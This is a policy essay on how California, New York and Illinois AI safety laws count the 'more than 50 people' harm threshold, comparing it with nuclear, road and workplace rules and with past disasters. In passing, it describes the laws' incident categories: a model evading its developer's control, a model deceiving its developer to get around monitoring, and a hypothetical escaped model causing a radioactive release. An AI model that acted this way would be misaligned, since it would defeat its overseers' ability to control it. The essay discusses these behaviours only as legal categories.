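A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the texts give no probability at which a risk becomes material. The test is the chance of harming more than 50 people, not the average number harmed. An attack with a 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 people would kill 100 on average, but it is a catastrophic risk only if a 1 percent chance is material. An attack certain to kill exactly 50 people and injure nobody else would not be a catastrophic risk.

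The developer's work must also "materially contribute" to the harm. This is probably a looser test than whether a person would have died without the model. It resembles the standard of the World Trade Center Health Program, whose doctors accept an illness if the dust was a significant factor in it. The test requires proof both that the model contributed to the incident and that the incident contributed to each death. New York's law expressly allows a large developer to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible. After a gas release, that factor could be smoking or influenza, as in the dispute over the London smog.

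The definition excludes some risks altogether. It leaves out risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this type. It also leaves out harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Finally, it leaves out lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover an American counterpart of the Windscale reactor, which made plutonium for weapons, if the government ran it lawfully.

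Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries are enough to meet the threshold. But the laws do not define "serious injury". They use "bodily injury" for some kinds of incident and "serious physical injury" for the most urgent reports, and do not define those terms either. Radiation sickness would surely qualify as a serious injury, and a cancer diagnosed twenty years later might. Including such cancers could change whether a disaster meets the threshold. The first projection for Windscale had only 20 deaths but up to 260 thyroid cancers.

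Property can be tangible or intangible, though a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The texts do not specify whether the cost of cleaning up contaminated land counts. Compensation for death and injury presumably isn't property damage, so little of Bhopal's $470 million settlement would count towards the $1 billion threshold.

The harm must arise from "a single incident", which is also undefined. Suppose a model attacks the computer systems of six hospitals over six months and ten patients die at each. The death toll is 60 if the attacks count as one incident, but only ten per incident if they count as six, which is well below the threshold.

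The phrase "arising from a single incident" very likely applies to deaths as well as property damage, which would mean that deaths from separate incidents can't be added together. The grammar also allows the phrase to apply only to property damage. But the list of dangerous conduct is attached to the same phrase, so on that reading a death would count even if it involved none of that conduct, which the legislatures are very unlikely to have intended.

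The list covers three kinds of conduct by a model. The first is giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

This list leaves out most harm caused by carelessness. If poor maintenance by a model running a pesticide factory caused a gas leak, thousands could die without any weapon, cyberattack or escape from control. Extremely reckless killing can count as murder, but killing through ordinary negligence does not. New York's original act was broader because it covered crimes of recklessness and gross negligence.

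California's act, New York's amendment and the engrossed Illinois bill (the version the state senate passed) set no time limit for counting deaths after an incident. The passage about 50 people is the same in the enrolled version, which the Illinois General Assembly sent to the governor. A death twenty years after an incident could therefore still count, but the texts do not require developers to keep looking for later deaths.

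### From 100 people to 50

The number was higher in earlier versions.

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Property damage | Must it be one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| California SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, original | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No |
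| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |

The July draft's wording appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month. By September the number was 50. The committee's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* analysis (2025) lists the main changes made to address opponents' concerns, such as dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list doesn't mention the lower number, which makes the bill stricter by widening the definition. Both analyses describe the threshold as a number of deaths and leave out injuries, a serious omission because injuries would often decide whether an event meets the threshold.

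The threshold for people fell from 100 to 50, while the property threshold stayed at $1 billion. Each person therefore corresponds to $20 million of property, up from $10 million.

The other change narrowed the definition by removing the words "scheme, or course of conduct". Those words would have covered harm that builds up through repeated acts, such as the six hospital attacks or a factory that discharges mercury for years. Without them, a developer has a good argument that such harm is a series of small incidents.

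New York adopted the same text after first passing a different bill. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", its term for harm above the threshold. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with California's wording almost verbatim, and legislators negotiated a few stronger provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and later signed the amendments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

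The amended law has no ban on deployment, and its maximum penalties are $1 million and $3 million. The amendments also removed a causation test for cases in which another person inflicts the harm. The test required that the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, that the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities, and that the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The phrase "materially contribute" is now the law's only causation standard for these cases.

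Illinois then built on both laws to create what Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, calls a state-driven national standard. The three states therefore did not choose 50 independently, so their agreement is not evidence that 50 is a particularly good number.

### Forecasting deaths

Large developers must apply the threshold before anyone is harmed. They must publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they do about it. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also give the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. The laws do not prescribe a method for estimating deaths, so two developers could reach different answers about the same danger because one included delayed deaths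 and the other did not.

Suppose a developer is worried that a model could help someone release radioactive material over a city. It estimates that the release would give a million people an extra dose of one millisievert each. At a risk of 5 percent per sievert, the calculation is:

1,000,000 people × 0.001 sieverts × 0.05 deaths per sievert = 50 deaths

That is one death short of "more than 50". If the developer instead used the National Academies' central estimate of 5.7 percent, the projection would be 57 deaths, with a range of about 27 to 122. If doses this small are harmless, the projection is zero. Nobody could identify any victims among the roughly 250,000 people who would die of cancer anyway.

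This release could still meet the law's definition, which covers a risk of more than 50 deaths, because the projection of 50 is an average. If the assumptions are right and each person's death is independent of the others, the actual number would exceed 50 about 46 percent of the time. Even with a projection of 40 deaths, there would be about a 5 percent chance of more than 50. The developer also has to consider how likely the release is, but a forecast just below the threshold is not a reason to call the risk immaterial.

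Counting non-fatal cancers could make the question easier. The National Academies estimate one extra cancer for every 100 people who each receive 100 millisieverts, which implies about 100 cancers from this release, roughly half of them fatal. If cancer is a serious injury, the projection is about 100 people, twice the threshold. The property damage might also be enough, since an average loss of just $1,000 per resident would reach $1 billion.

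The forecast also affects employees who raise concerns. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for critical safety incidents when they disclose what they reasonably believe is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee who warned about the radioactive release might have to defend counting statistical deaths to show that the danger was a catastrophic risk. The employee would have an easier case if the developer had also broken the law, because the protection also covers disclosures of violations.

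### Reporting harm that has happened

The laws use the threshold differently after an event. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, including "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". California gives developers 15 days after they discover the incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours after they learn enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

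It is unclear how many people must be harmed before a catastrophic risk has materialised. On the stricter reading, more than 50 people must be dead or seriously injured, because the risk is defined by that outcome. But one could also argue that the risk materialises when the dangerous event happens. If someone used a model's help to release nerve gas in a crowded station and only 12 people died, the release would still have been exactly what the developer was supposed to guard against. New York's original act was clearer, because it required a report of a "known incidence of critical harm".

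On the stricter reading, the radioactive release might never become reportable under this heading. Nobody would have died of cancer after 72 hours or 15 days, and although the deaths might have occurred by fifty years later, no register would show them. A developer could therefore correctly list the release as a catastrophic risk but have no duty to report it as a catastrophe after it happened, unless the property damage passed $1 billion.

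The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois helps with deaths that have already happened. In the invented town with the gas leak, the university group estimated 30 to 210 excess deaths. With an estimate like that, a developer could reasonably believe that the number was above 50 without a list of names. The standard helps less with projected deaths, because the developer must believe that an incident "has occurred". California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which sounds more like knowledge than belief.

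A death toll that rises slowly delays the report but does not necessarily remove the duty to file one. If the 51st person died five years after an incident, the reporting period would presumably start when the developer learned of that death. Developers may amend a filed report but do not have to.

In many cases, nobody would need to count to 50, because two other types of critical safety incident require only one death or bodily injury. The first is accessing, modifying or stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, without authorisation. The second is loss of control of a model. Another type requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

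The threshold of 50 therefore matters most when a model works as intended and someone uses it to do harm. The clearest case is a customer who gets expert help with a weapon. Nobody has stolen the weights and the developer has not lost control, so the duty to report depends on whether a catastrophic risk has materialised. The list of dangerous conduct does not include conventional cyberattacks directed by a person, so apart from the hypothetical case of an autonomous crime, the threshold matters mostly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Except for nuclear explosions, the effects of these weapons can be as hard to count as those at Bhopal, Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl.

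If a law's threshold is one death, the size of the toll is irrelevant, but someone still has to prove that the model caused a death. Suppose a model escaped control and caused a radioactive release like the one at Windscale. If a court accepted statistical evidence, a projection of either 20 or 125 deaths would be enough, because both make at least one death almost certain. Neither would be enough if the court required a named victim.

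The developer is the first to decide whether to report. Members of the public can also file reports, so a survivors' group or an epidemiologist could submit a higher count, but the state agencies are not required to review reports from anyone except developers. All three laws exempt developers' reports from public-records requests. The agencies will publish anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

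If a large developer wrongly decides that an incident is below the threshold, the attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million in California, or up to $3 million for a repeated violation in the other two states. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is. A developer that reports on time does not owe a penalty merely because more people died, so the laws give it only a modest reason to want a low count. Bad publicity and private lawsuits are probably stronger reasons.

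A federal reporting standard could eventually replace the state deadlines, because each law lets developers follow one that the state has designated as substantially equivalent or stricter.

### The disasters under the current wording

The table shows how the current definition would apply to past disasters if a frontier model had contributed to each in one of the three listed ways, for example by attacking a plant's control system without human oversight. The results are inferences from the wording of the laws, not rulings by a court or agency.

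| Disaster | Identified deaths | All estimated deaths | Serious injuries | Over $1 billion in property damage? | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potomac air collision | 67 | 67 | None | No | Yes |
| Chernobyl | 28–64 | 4,000–60,000 | 134 cases of radiation sickness | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Bhopal | 5,479 | Up to about 25,000 | At least 3,199 permanent disabilities | Probably not | Yes |
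| Fukushima | 2,350, none from radiation | Slightly more, if radiation causes a few cancers | 13 injuries in the indictment, not all necessarily serious | Almost certainly | Probably |
| Sverdlovsk | 66 | About 70 | 32 survivors in the Soviet count | Probably not | Yes |
| Windscale | 0 | 20–125 | None identified, but up to 260 projected cancers | Probably not | Yes |
| London smog | No list | 4,000–12,000 | No count | Unclear | Doubtful |
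| Minamata | No official toll | No reliable total | About 3,000 certified patients | Unclear | Doubtful |

Chernobyl passes the threshold of 50 on injuries, because the early cases of radiation sickness alone exceed it. At Bhopal, the deaths and the injuries are each far above 50, whether the official or unofficial tolls are used.

Fukushima is easier to fit under the laws' threshold by property damage than by deaths, because there is no need to decide whether evacuation deaths count as "arising from" the accident. The evacuation displaced 164,865 people at its peak, so an average loss of about $6,000 each would reach $1 billion, even without counting the three ruined reactors.

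The deaths at Sverdlovsk exceed the threshold of 50 by 16, and counting the survivors widens the margin. A developer's lawyers would have to show that 46 of the 96 people in the Soviet count did not have anthrax from the leak to bring the total down to 50. Neither those 96 cases nor the 67 deaths in the Potomac collision would have met the older threshold of more than 100 people. Lowering the number from 100 to 50 therefore changes the result for two of the eight disasters in the table, both of which killed dozens of people quickly.

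Whether the Windscale fire meets the threshold depends entirely on how one counts. It has no identified victims, few signs of early injury and probably too little property damage to qualify. It falls below the threshold with the 1982 projection of 20 deaths but passes with the later projection of about 100. Counting the projected thyroid cancers as serious injuries would put it above 50 from the start.

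London's smog killed far more than 50 people by any credible estimate, but those estimates are statistical, so a court that required named victims would have none. The smog also came from many chimneys over several days, so a developer could argue that it was not a single incident. Minamata's victims are identified and seriously injured, but the factory poisoned them over years, and a court could well treat that as a course of conduct, the phrase that California dropped. A more accurate death toll would not settle whether either disaster counts under these laws.

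### A bill that would reward a high count

A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield AI developers from liability when the harm is above a threshold of 100 people. Under the laws in the table, a developer has some reason to argue for a low count, because a count of 50 or less can mean it has nothing to report. Under SB 3444, a developer that otherwise qualified for the shield would want a high count.

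In the invented town, the coroner found 3 deaths, the public health team 40 and the university group 120. If the question were whether to report the gas leak, the company's lawyers would cite the public health team's 40. If families sued and the question were whether the shield applied, the same lawyers would cite the university's 120. They would then have reason to favour long counting windows, excess mortality and a broad definition of serious injury, while the families' lawyers would have to argue that many of the deaths were not caused by the gas.

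The families' interests would also conflict, because each family needs to prove that its own relative died because of the leak, but every death another family proves brings the total closer to the point at which they all lose their claims. At Bhopal, survivors' groups spent decades trying to get more deaths recognised. Under a shield that applied above 100 deaths, a similar campaign could defeat the families' own claims.

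Delayed deaths would make the problem worse. Japanese committees were still adding people to Fukushima's toll fourteen years after the accident. If a developer's toll was 90 when the first families sued and reached 110 ten years later, the developer could claim the shield in the remaining cases, unless the law set a cutoff date for the count.

If SB 3444 applied alongside SB 315, a developer would fare worst with 51 to 99 casualties, because it would have to report the incident and could still face the families' lawsuits. With 50 or fewer, it might have nothing to report. With 100 or more, it would have to report but could claim the shield. A developer facing a disputed toll of 80 would then have reason to argue for a lower or a higher number, depending on whether the reporting duty or the lawsuits would cost it more.

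SB 315 has no such shield. In the version the state senate passed, the bill's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so families can still sue under other laws, no matter how many people die.

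## Rules that would settle the count

Some other laws that faced the same problem have rules for which deaths count or how serious an accident must be. These rules make the answer clear by ignoring some deaths or by measuring something easier to establish than deaths. None of them was written for AI, so we can only infer how they would work in the AI laws.

### A fixed number of days

Most governments count a death as a road death only if the person dies within 30 days of the crash. In the UK Parliament's *Road accident fatalities*, a British transport minister traced the rule to a 1968 convention in Vienna. According to the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, the international definition also requires that the crash caused the death, and it excludes suicides. US aviation has the same 30-day limit, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*. But the choice of limit is partly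 a matter of habit. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Fatality Definition/Reporting by Mode* (2015) lists a limit of 30 days for urban rail transit but only 24 hours for railways, so a passenger who died two days after a crash would count as a death on urban transit but not on a railway.

A fixed window lets officials close the count after a month, but it leaves out some people who clearly died of the accident. Streetsblog USA's *When Victims Die More Than 30 Days After a Crash* (2024) describes Ben Sears, a nine-year-old whom a pickup driver hit in 2016. He died of his injuries five years later, and the federal total does not include him. The US road safety regulator defends the limit by saying that everyone who uses the statistics needs the same definition, and that 98 percent of crash deaths happen within 30 days. The other 2 percent came to 867 people in 2022.

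Missing 2 percent of deaths may be acceptable for a quick and consistent count, but the share missed is far larger in slower disasters. Young and Hsiang estimate that only about 0.6 percent of the deaths a hurricane eventually causes occur in the month it strikes. In the invented town with the gas leak, a 30-day rule would give the coroner's toll of 3 and exclude nearly all of the lung disease.

The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires employers to report a worker's death from COVID-19 only if it comes within 30 days of exposure at work, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. If a worker caught the virus at work and died on the 35th day, the employer would not have to report the death, even if nobody disputed the cause.

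A time window can also apply to injuries. FindLaw, a legal reference site, reproduces a US public transport rule that counts an injury as serious if it requires more than 48 hours in hospital, starting within seven days. Some other injuries, including most fractures, also qualify. A similar definition would fill a gap in the AI laws, and it would cover the Chernobyl workers whom doctors admitted at once. But it would work badly for infections. Anthrax patients in Sverdlovsk fell ill over several weeks, so some would have reached hospital too late to count unless the seven days ran from their first symptoms.

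California criminal law presumes that a killing was not criminal if the victim dies more than three years and a day after the act, but the prosecution can overcome that presumption (California *Penal Code section 194*). Under CALCRIM's standard instruction, *Presumption That Killing Not Criminal* (2017), jurors must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt. Unlike the 30-day rules, this law lets a late death count if the evidence is good enough.

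This presumption might affect SB 53, California's AI law, because the law's list of conduct includes anything a model does unsupervised that would be murder if a person did it. Suppose a model poisons a water supply and the victims all die of cancer more than four years later. The developer could argue that California law presumes these killings were not murder.

The argument would probably make little difference. The poisoning might still count as assault, which is on the same list and doesn't require a death, or the model might have escaped its developer's control, which is also on the list. The presumption also concerns whether a killing was a crime, not how many deaths to count. If one victim died within three years, that death could make the act murder, and section 194 wouldn't stop later deaths from counting towards the 50.

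### Doses, hospital patients and dollars

Under US nuclear liability law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides after an accident whether it was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". If it was, people who sue do not have to prove that the operator was negligent, and they have longer to bring a claim. They must still prove that they were harmed and that the accident caused the harm.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences* sets two tests that an accident must pass to qualify. An accident passes the test for the release if someone outside the site received, or could have received, a dose above a set limit, such as 200 millisieverts to the whole body or 300 to the thyroid. Contamination above set levels on at least 100 square metres of property outside the site is also enough to pass this test.

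The other test concerns harm, and an accident can pass it in any of three ways:

- Five or more people outside the site die or go to hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury from the material.
- One person suffers at least $2.5 million in damage, or everyone together suffers at least $5 million.
- At least 50 people suffer $5,000 or more each, and the total is at least $1 million.

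If the commission announces an inquiry but makes no finding within 90 days, the accident does not qualify, although the commission can extend the deadline. This default settles whether the accident qualifies even when the evidence is inconclusive.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied these tests after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The reactor suffered heavy damage, and the governor advised some people within five miles to leave. But the commission ruled in its *Determination* (1980) that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, because too little radiation had left the site.

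The staff had tried hard to avoid underestimating the doses. In one calculation, they assumed a person who kept moving throughout the accident to wherever radiation was highest. Even the upper-bound doses were 4 to 25 times below the limits. The most exposed real person probably received about 0.75 millisieverts. Lawyers for local residents argued that a child who stayed downwind at the site boundary for all 43 days of iodine releases would have passed the thyroid limit. The commission replied that no such child could realistically have existed.

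The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made no finding on harm. Residents were claiming for mental suffering, lost business and lower house prices, which nobody could add up without long litigation. The commission also doubted that Congress had meant to include losses not caused by a substantial release. Its *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000) reported that payments, mostly for the evacuation, had passed $70 million, 14 times the $5 million in the rule.

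The outcome shows that a fixed test can rest on a wrong assumption about how accidents cause damage. The rule's drafters thought it extremely unlikely that an accident could cause that much damage without a large release. Three Mile Island came close to causing that much without one, because fear of a release had emptied the area. The test for deaths and hospital patients has the same weakness. It would exclude the patients who died in the Fukushima evacuation, because radiation did not injure them, and nearly all of Chernobyl's early deaths, because those people were working on the site.

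The process was also slow. The commission announced its inquiry in July 1979 and ruled in April 1980. The campaign group Public Citizen had petitioned for a finding in the residents' favour and for new criteria, but the commission did not formally deny the petition until October 2000. James Riccio, an analyst for the group, remarked bitterly on how the denial would sound to neighbours of the plant who were "now battling cancers" (Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000)). The ruling meant only that claimants had to sue under the ordinary rules, and did not decide whether the accident caused anyone's cancer.

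The commission concluded in 2000 that property damage would almost always pass the test before injuries did. That may not be true of the AI laws, because their limit for people is about ten times as high as the nuclear rule's, but their limit for property is 200 times as high. The $70 million paid after Three Mile Island would be far below that property limit of $1 billion.

### Measuring the release

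Officials can also rank an accident by how much material escaped, which they can often estimate long before anyone knows the toll. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale does this in part. It has seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Under the IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), officials rate the effect on people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and the failure of safety systems, then use the highest of the three ratings. A single death from radiation is enough for Level 4. Chernobyl is rated Level 7 and Three Mile Island Level 5.

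Japan's nuclear regulator raised Fukushima from Level 5 to Level 7 on 12 April 2011, a month after the tsunami (Dalton, 2011, *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*). The rating depended on the size of the radioactive release, not on casualties. Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *International Nuclear Event Scale (INES)* gives the Level 7 threshold as the equivalent of several tens of thousands of terabecquerels of iodine-131. (A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second.) The government later estimated the Fukushima release at 770,000 terabecquerels, so even a large error would not have changed the level.

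A measurement like this settles an accident's level quickly, but it doesn't show how many people died. Chernobyl and Fukushima share the top level, yet radiation sickness killed 28 people at Chernobyl and nobody at Fukushima. Wind, shelter and the number of people nearby can affect the death toll more than the amount released. According to the manual, doses may be a poor guide to how serious an accident was, since an efficient evacuation can keep them low.

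The scale couldn't go into an AI law unchanged. It covers only civil uses of radioactive material and leaves out chemical hazards and malicious acts, whereas the AI laws are concerned largely with weapons. A legislature could write a similar table of quantities for nerve agents, toxic gases and germs, but not for cyberattacks, which release no substance to measure. The table would also have to take into account the number of people in the affected area, because a gram of anthrax spores is much less dangerous in a sealed laboratory than in a city's air.

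### Expected deaths by formula

A law could instead prescribe how to calculate the deaths. In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed something close to this. One of three options for replacing its test of harm was a collective dose of 100,000 person-rems within 50 miles of the plant. In modern units that is 1,000 person-sieverts. At a risk of 5 percent per sievert, the expected number of deaths is:

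1,000 person-sieverts × 0.05 deaths per person-sievert = 50 deaths

The match with the AI laws is a coincidence, and the commission did not express the limit as a number of deaths. At the 1 percent risk that experts used at the Vienna conference in 1986, the same dose would have meant 10 deaths. A legislature therefore has to choose whether to fix the dose, and let the corresponding number of deaths change, or fix the number of deaths. If it fixes the number of deaths, an accident can cross the threshold decades later because scientists have revised the risk, as happened with the projections for Windscale.

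The 50-mile limit would also have removed much of the dispute over tiny doses. Most of the people who received a fraction of a millisievert from Chernobyl lived hundreds of miles away, so the limit would exclude them whether or not the linear no-threshold model is accurate at such low doses.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew the proposal in 2000, but not because of any objection to collective dose. The same option would have cut the whole-body dose in the release test from 200 millisieverts to 50, a dose that does not normally make people feel ill. Eight of the ten commenters who took a position on changing the criteria wanted to keep the existing ones, and several warned that a lower limit would apply to events that were not extraordinary.

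The strongest objection to a formula is that people would mistake its result for a real death toll. UNSCEAR refuses to make such projections partly for that reason. The nuclear rule offers a partial remedy by stressing that its dose limits are only administrative and do not mark the point where radiation becomes harmful. An AI law could include a similar warning. But a formula also needs data, and for many poisons and germs, no exposed group has been studied as well as the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

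### Provisional findings

Officials can give an early answer and still reach an accurate one if they can revise it. Under the event scale, a country that lacks information can publish a provisional rating and later a final one, with an explanation of any difference, according to the Spanish industry association Foro Nuclear's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. US rules on hazardous materials, as the U.S. Department of Transportation summarised them in 2014, required a written report of certain incidents within 30 days and, in some circumstances, including a death, a follow-up within a year.

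The AI laws let the developer decide whether to amend a report. A legislature could require updates after, say, one, five and twenty years, and make the state's health department responsible for the later ones, because the developer may no longer exist by then.

Review dates determine when officials count deaths but not how. Twenty years after Chernobyl, reviewers would still have disagreed about which survivors and thyroid cancer patients to include. A schedule also needs an end date, because if a finding stays open forever, a company and its insurer can never be sure what they owe. Bhopal's register, however, closed too early for many victims.

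### Four disasters under the rules

The table applies these rules to four accidents. Rows that count people use a threshold of more than 50. The table uses the US nuclear test's own limits and treats Level 7 on the event scale as a proxy for a large toll. The formula applies a rate of 5 percent per sievert to everyone exposed.

| Rule | Chernobyl | Bhopal | Fukushima | Windscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
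| Deaths within 30 days | No, at most 32 | Yes, within days | Probably by April 2011, if evacuation deaths count | No |
| Deaths and serious injuries within 30 days | Yes, within days | Yes, within days | Probably by April 2011, if evacuation deaths count | No |
| US nuclear test | Yes, on thyroid doses and property damage | Does not cover chemicals | Probably, on contamination and evacuation costs | Probably not |
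| Size of release | Yes, Level 7 | Does not cover chemicals | Yes, on 12 April 2011 | Military, so outside the scale's scope |
| Expected deaths | Yes, by August 1986 | No dose data | Possibly | Yes, once the estimate includes polonium |
| Identified deaths, reviewed after 1, 5 and 20 years | No, no, then disputed | Yes, at the first review | Yes, by the five-year review | No at all three |

At Fukushima, 43 hospital patients died immediately after the evacuation, and the extra deaths in Minamisoma's nursing homes probably brought the toll above 50 within a month. Expected deaths would pass 50 at a collective dose of just over 1,000 person-sieverts, which two million people would reach at about half a millisievert each. A strict formula could therefore put Fukushima above 50 even though Gale expects few cancer deaths, if any.

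Windscale is the hardest case. The highest measured thyroid dose was about half the limit in the nuclear test. The accident would qualify only under a formula that included polonium and used a risk factor experts adopted decades later.

Counting early injuries along with deaths seems to be the best simple rule. It would have covered Chernobyl and Bhopal within days, and doctors can apply it using hospital records. The AI laws already include injuries, so they would need only a definition of "serious injury" and a time window. The rule would still miss a release like Windscale's, which caused no visible harm to anyone.

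### Forecasts, reports and lawsuits

An AI law can use different counting rules for different purposes. A 30-day window would be a mistake for forecasts of what a model could do, because a developer could then ignore a radioactive release whose victims would die of cancer. A prescribed formula suits forecasts better. Nobody has died yet, so there are no victims to identify, and regulators could compare two developers' forecasts if both used the same risk factors. The law would have to define separately how likely a disaster must be before the risk is "material".

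Reports after an incident need a trigger that works within days, and the workplace rules again offer a useful model. An employer must report a death within eight hours of learning that the worker died and that the cause was work-related, but doesn't have to settle every medical question first. Employers must also report a fatal heart attack at work if it is work-related, and the local OSHA office then decides whether to investigate (Code of Federal Regulations).

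An AI law could likewise require a report as soon as someone has released a weapon with a model's help or five people are in hospital, with a fuller count to follow. The state would have more reports of minor events to read, but that is a small problem compared with learning of a major one too late.

A short window would be unfair to people like Ben Sears if it also limited who could recover damages. The nuclear law avoids this by having the commission decide whether the event was extraordinary and a court decide whether it harmed a particular claimant. Someone who develops cancer ten years later can still sue, although the cause may be hard to prove.

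A fixed window would make more sense for SB 3444, Illinois's proposed liability shield, because families would know early whether the shield applied to their claims.

### The case for leaving the words open

Legislators may have good reasons not to write these rules into law. Nobody knows what a catastrophe involving AI would look like, so a precise rule could specify the wrong things. Congress devised the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" with a sudden, large release of radioactive material in mind, but the first serious accident at an American nuclear power plant unfolded slowly and did most of its damage through evacuation. The dollar amounts in the rule also haven't changed since 1968, so inflation has made them steadily easier to reach.

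In 1980 the commission described its dose limits as a guide to what "substantial" means, because measurements always have a margin of error. It would have accepted a realistic estimate in the same general range as the limits, but it warned that unlimited discretion would defeat the purpose of setting criteria in advance. A court interpreting "more than 50 people" could take a similar approach after considering all the evidence about a particular disaster.

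Few disputes may ever reach a court, because outsiders can't request developers' reports. If a developer counts 45 casualties where an epidemiologist would count 60, the epidemiologist may never see the figures. Open wording works best where judges regularly explain it in published decisions, as they do for negligence. For a duty to report within 72 hours, a rough rule that everybody knows is probably better than a good one that a court supplies years later.

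Regulators could propose the rule instead of legislators, but California gives them less room to do so than Illinois. In *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), the legislature called for "standardized, and objective reporting", but the annual review that the act requires covers only the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers subject to the law, not the definition of catastrophic risk. Under the version of Illinois's SB 315 that the state senate passed, the agency that receives the reports must publish its own report each year from 2029 and can recommend any change to the act (Illinois General Assembly). It could propose a time window, a definition of serious injury or a set of risk factors before a disaster showed that one was needed.
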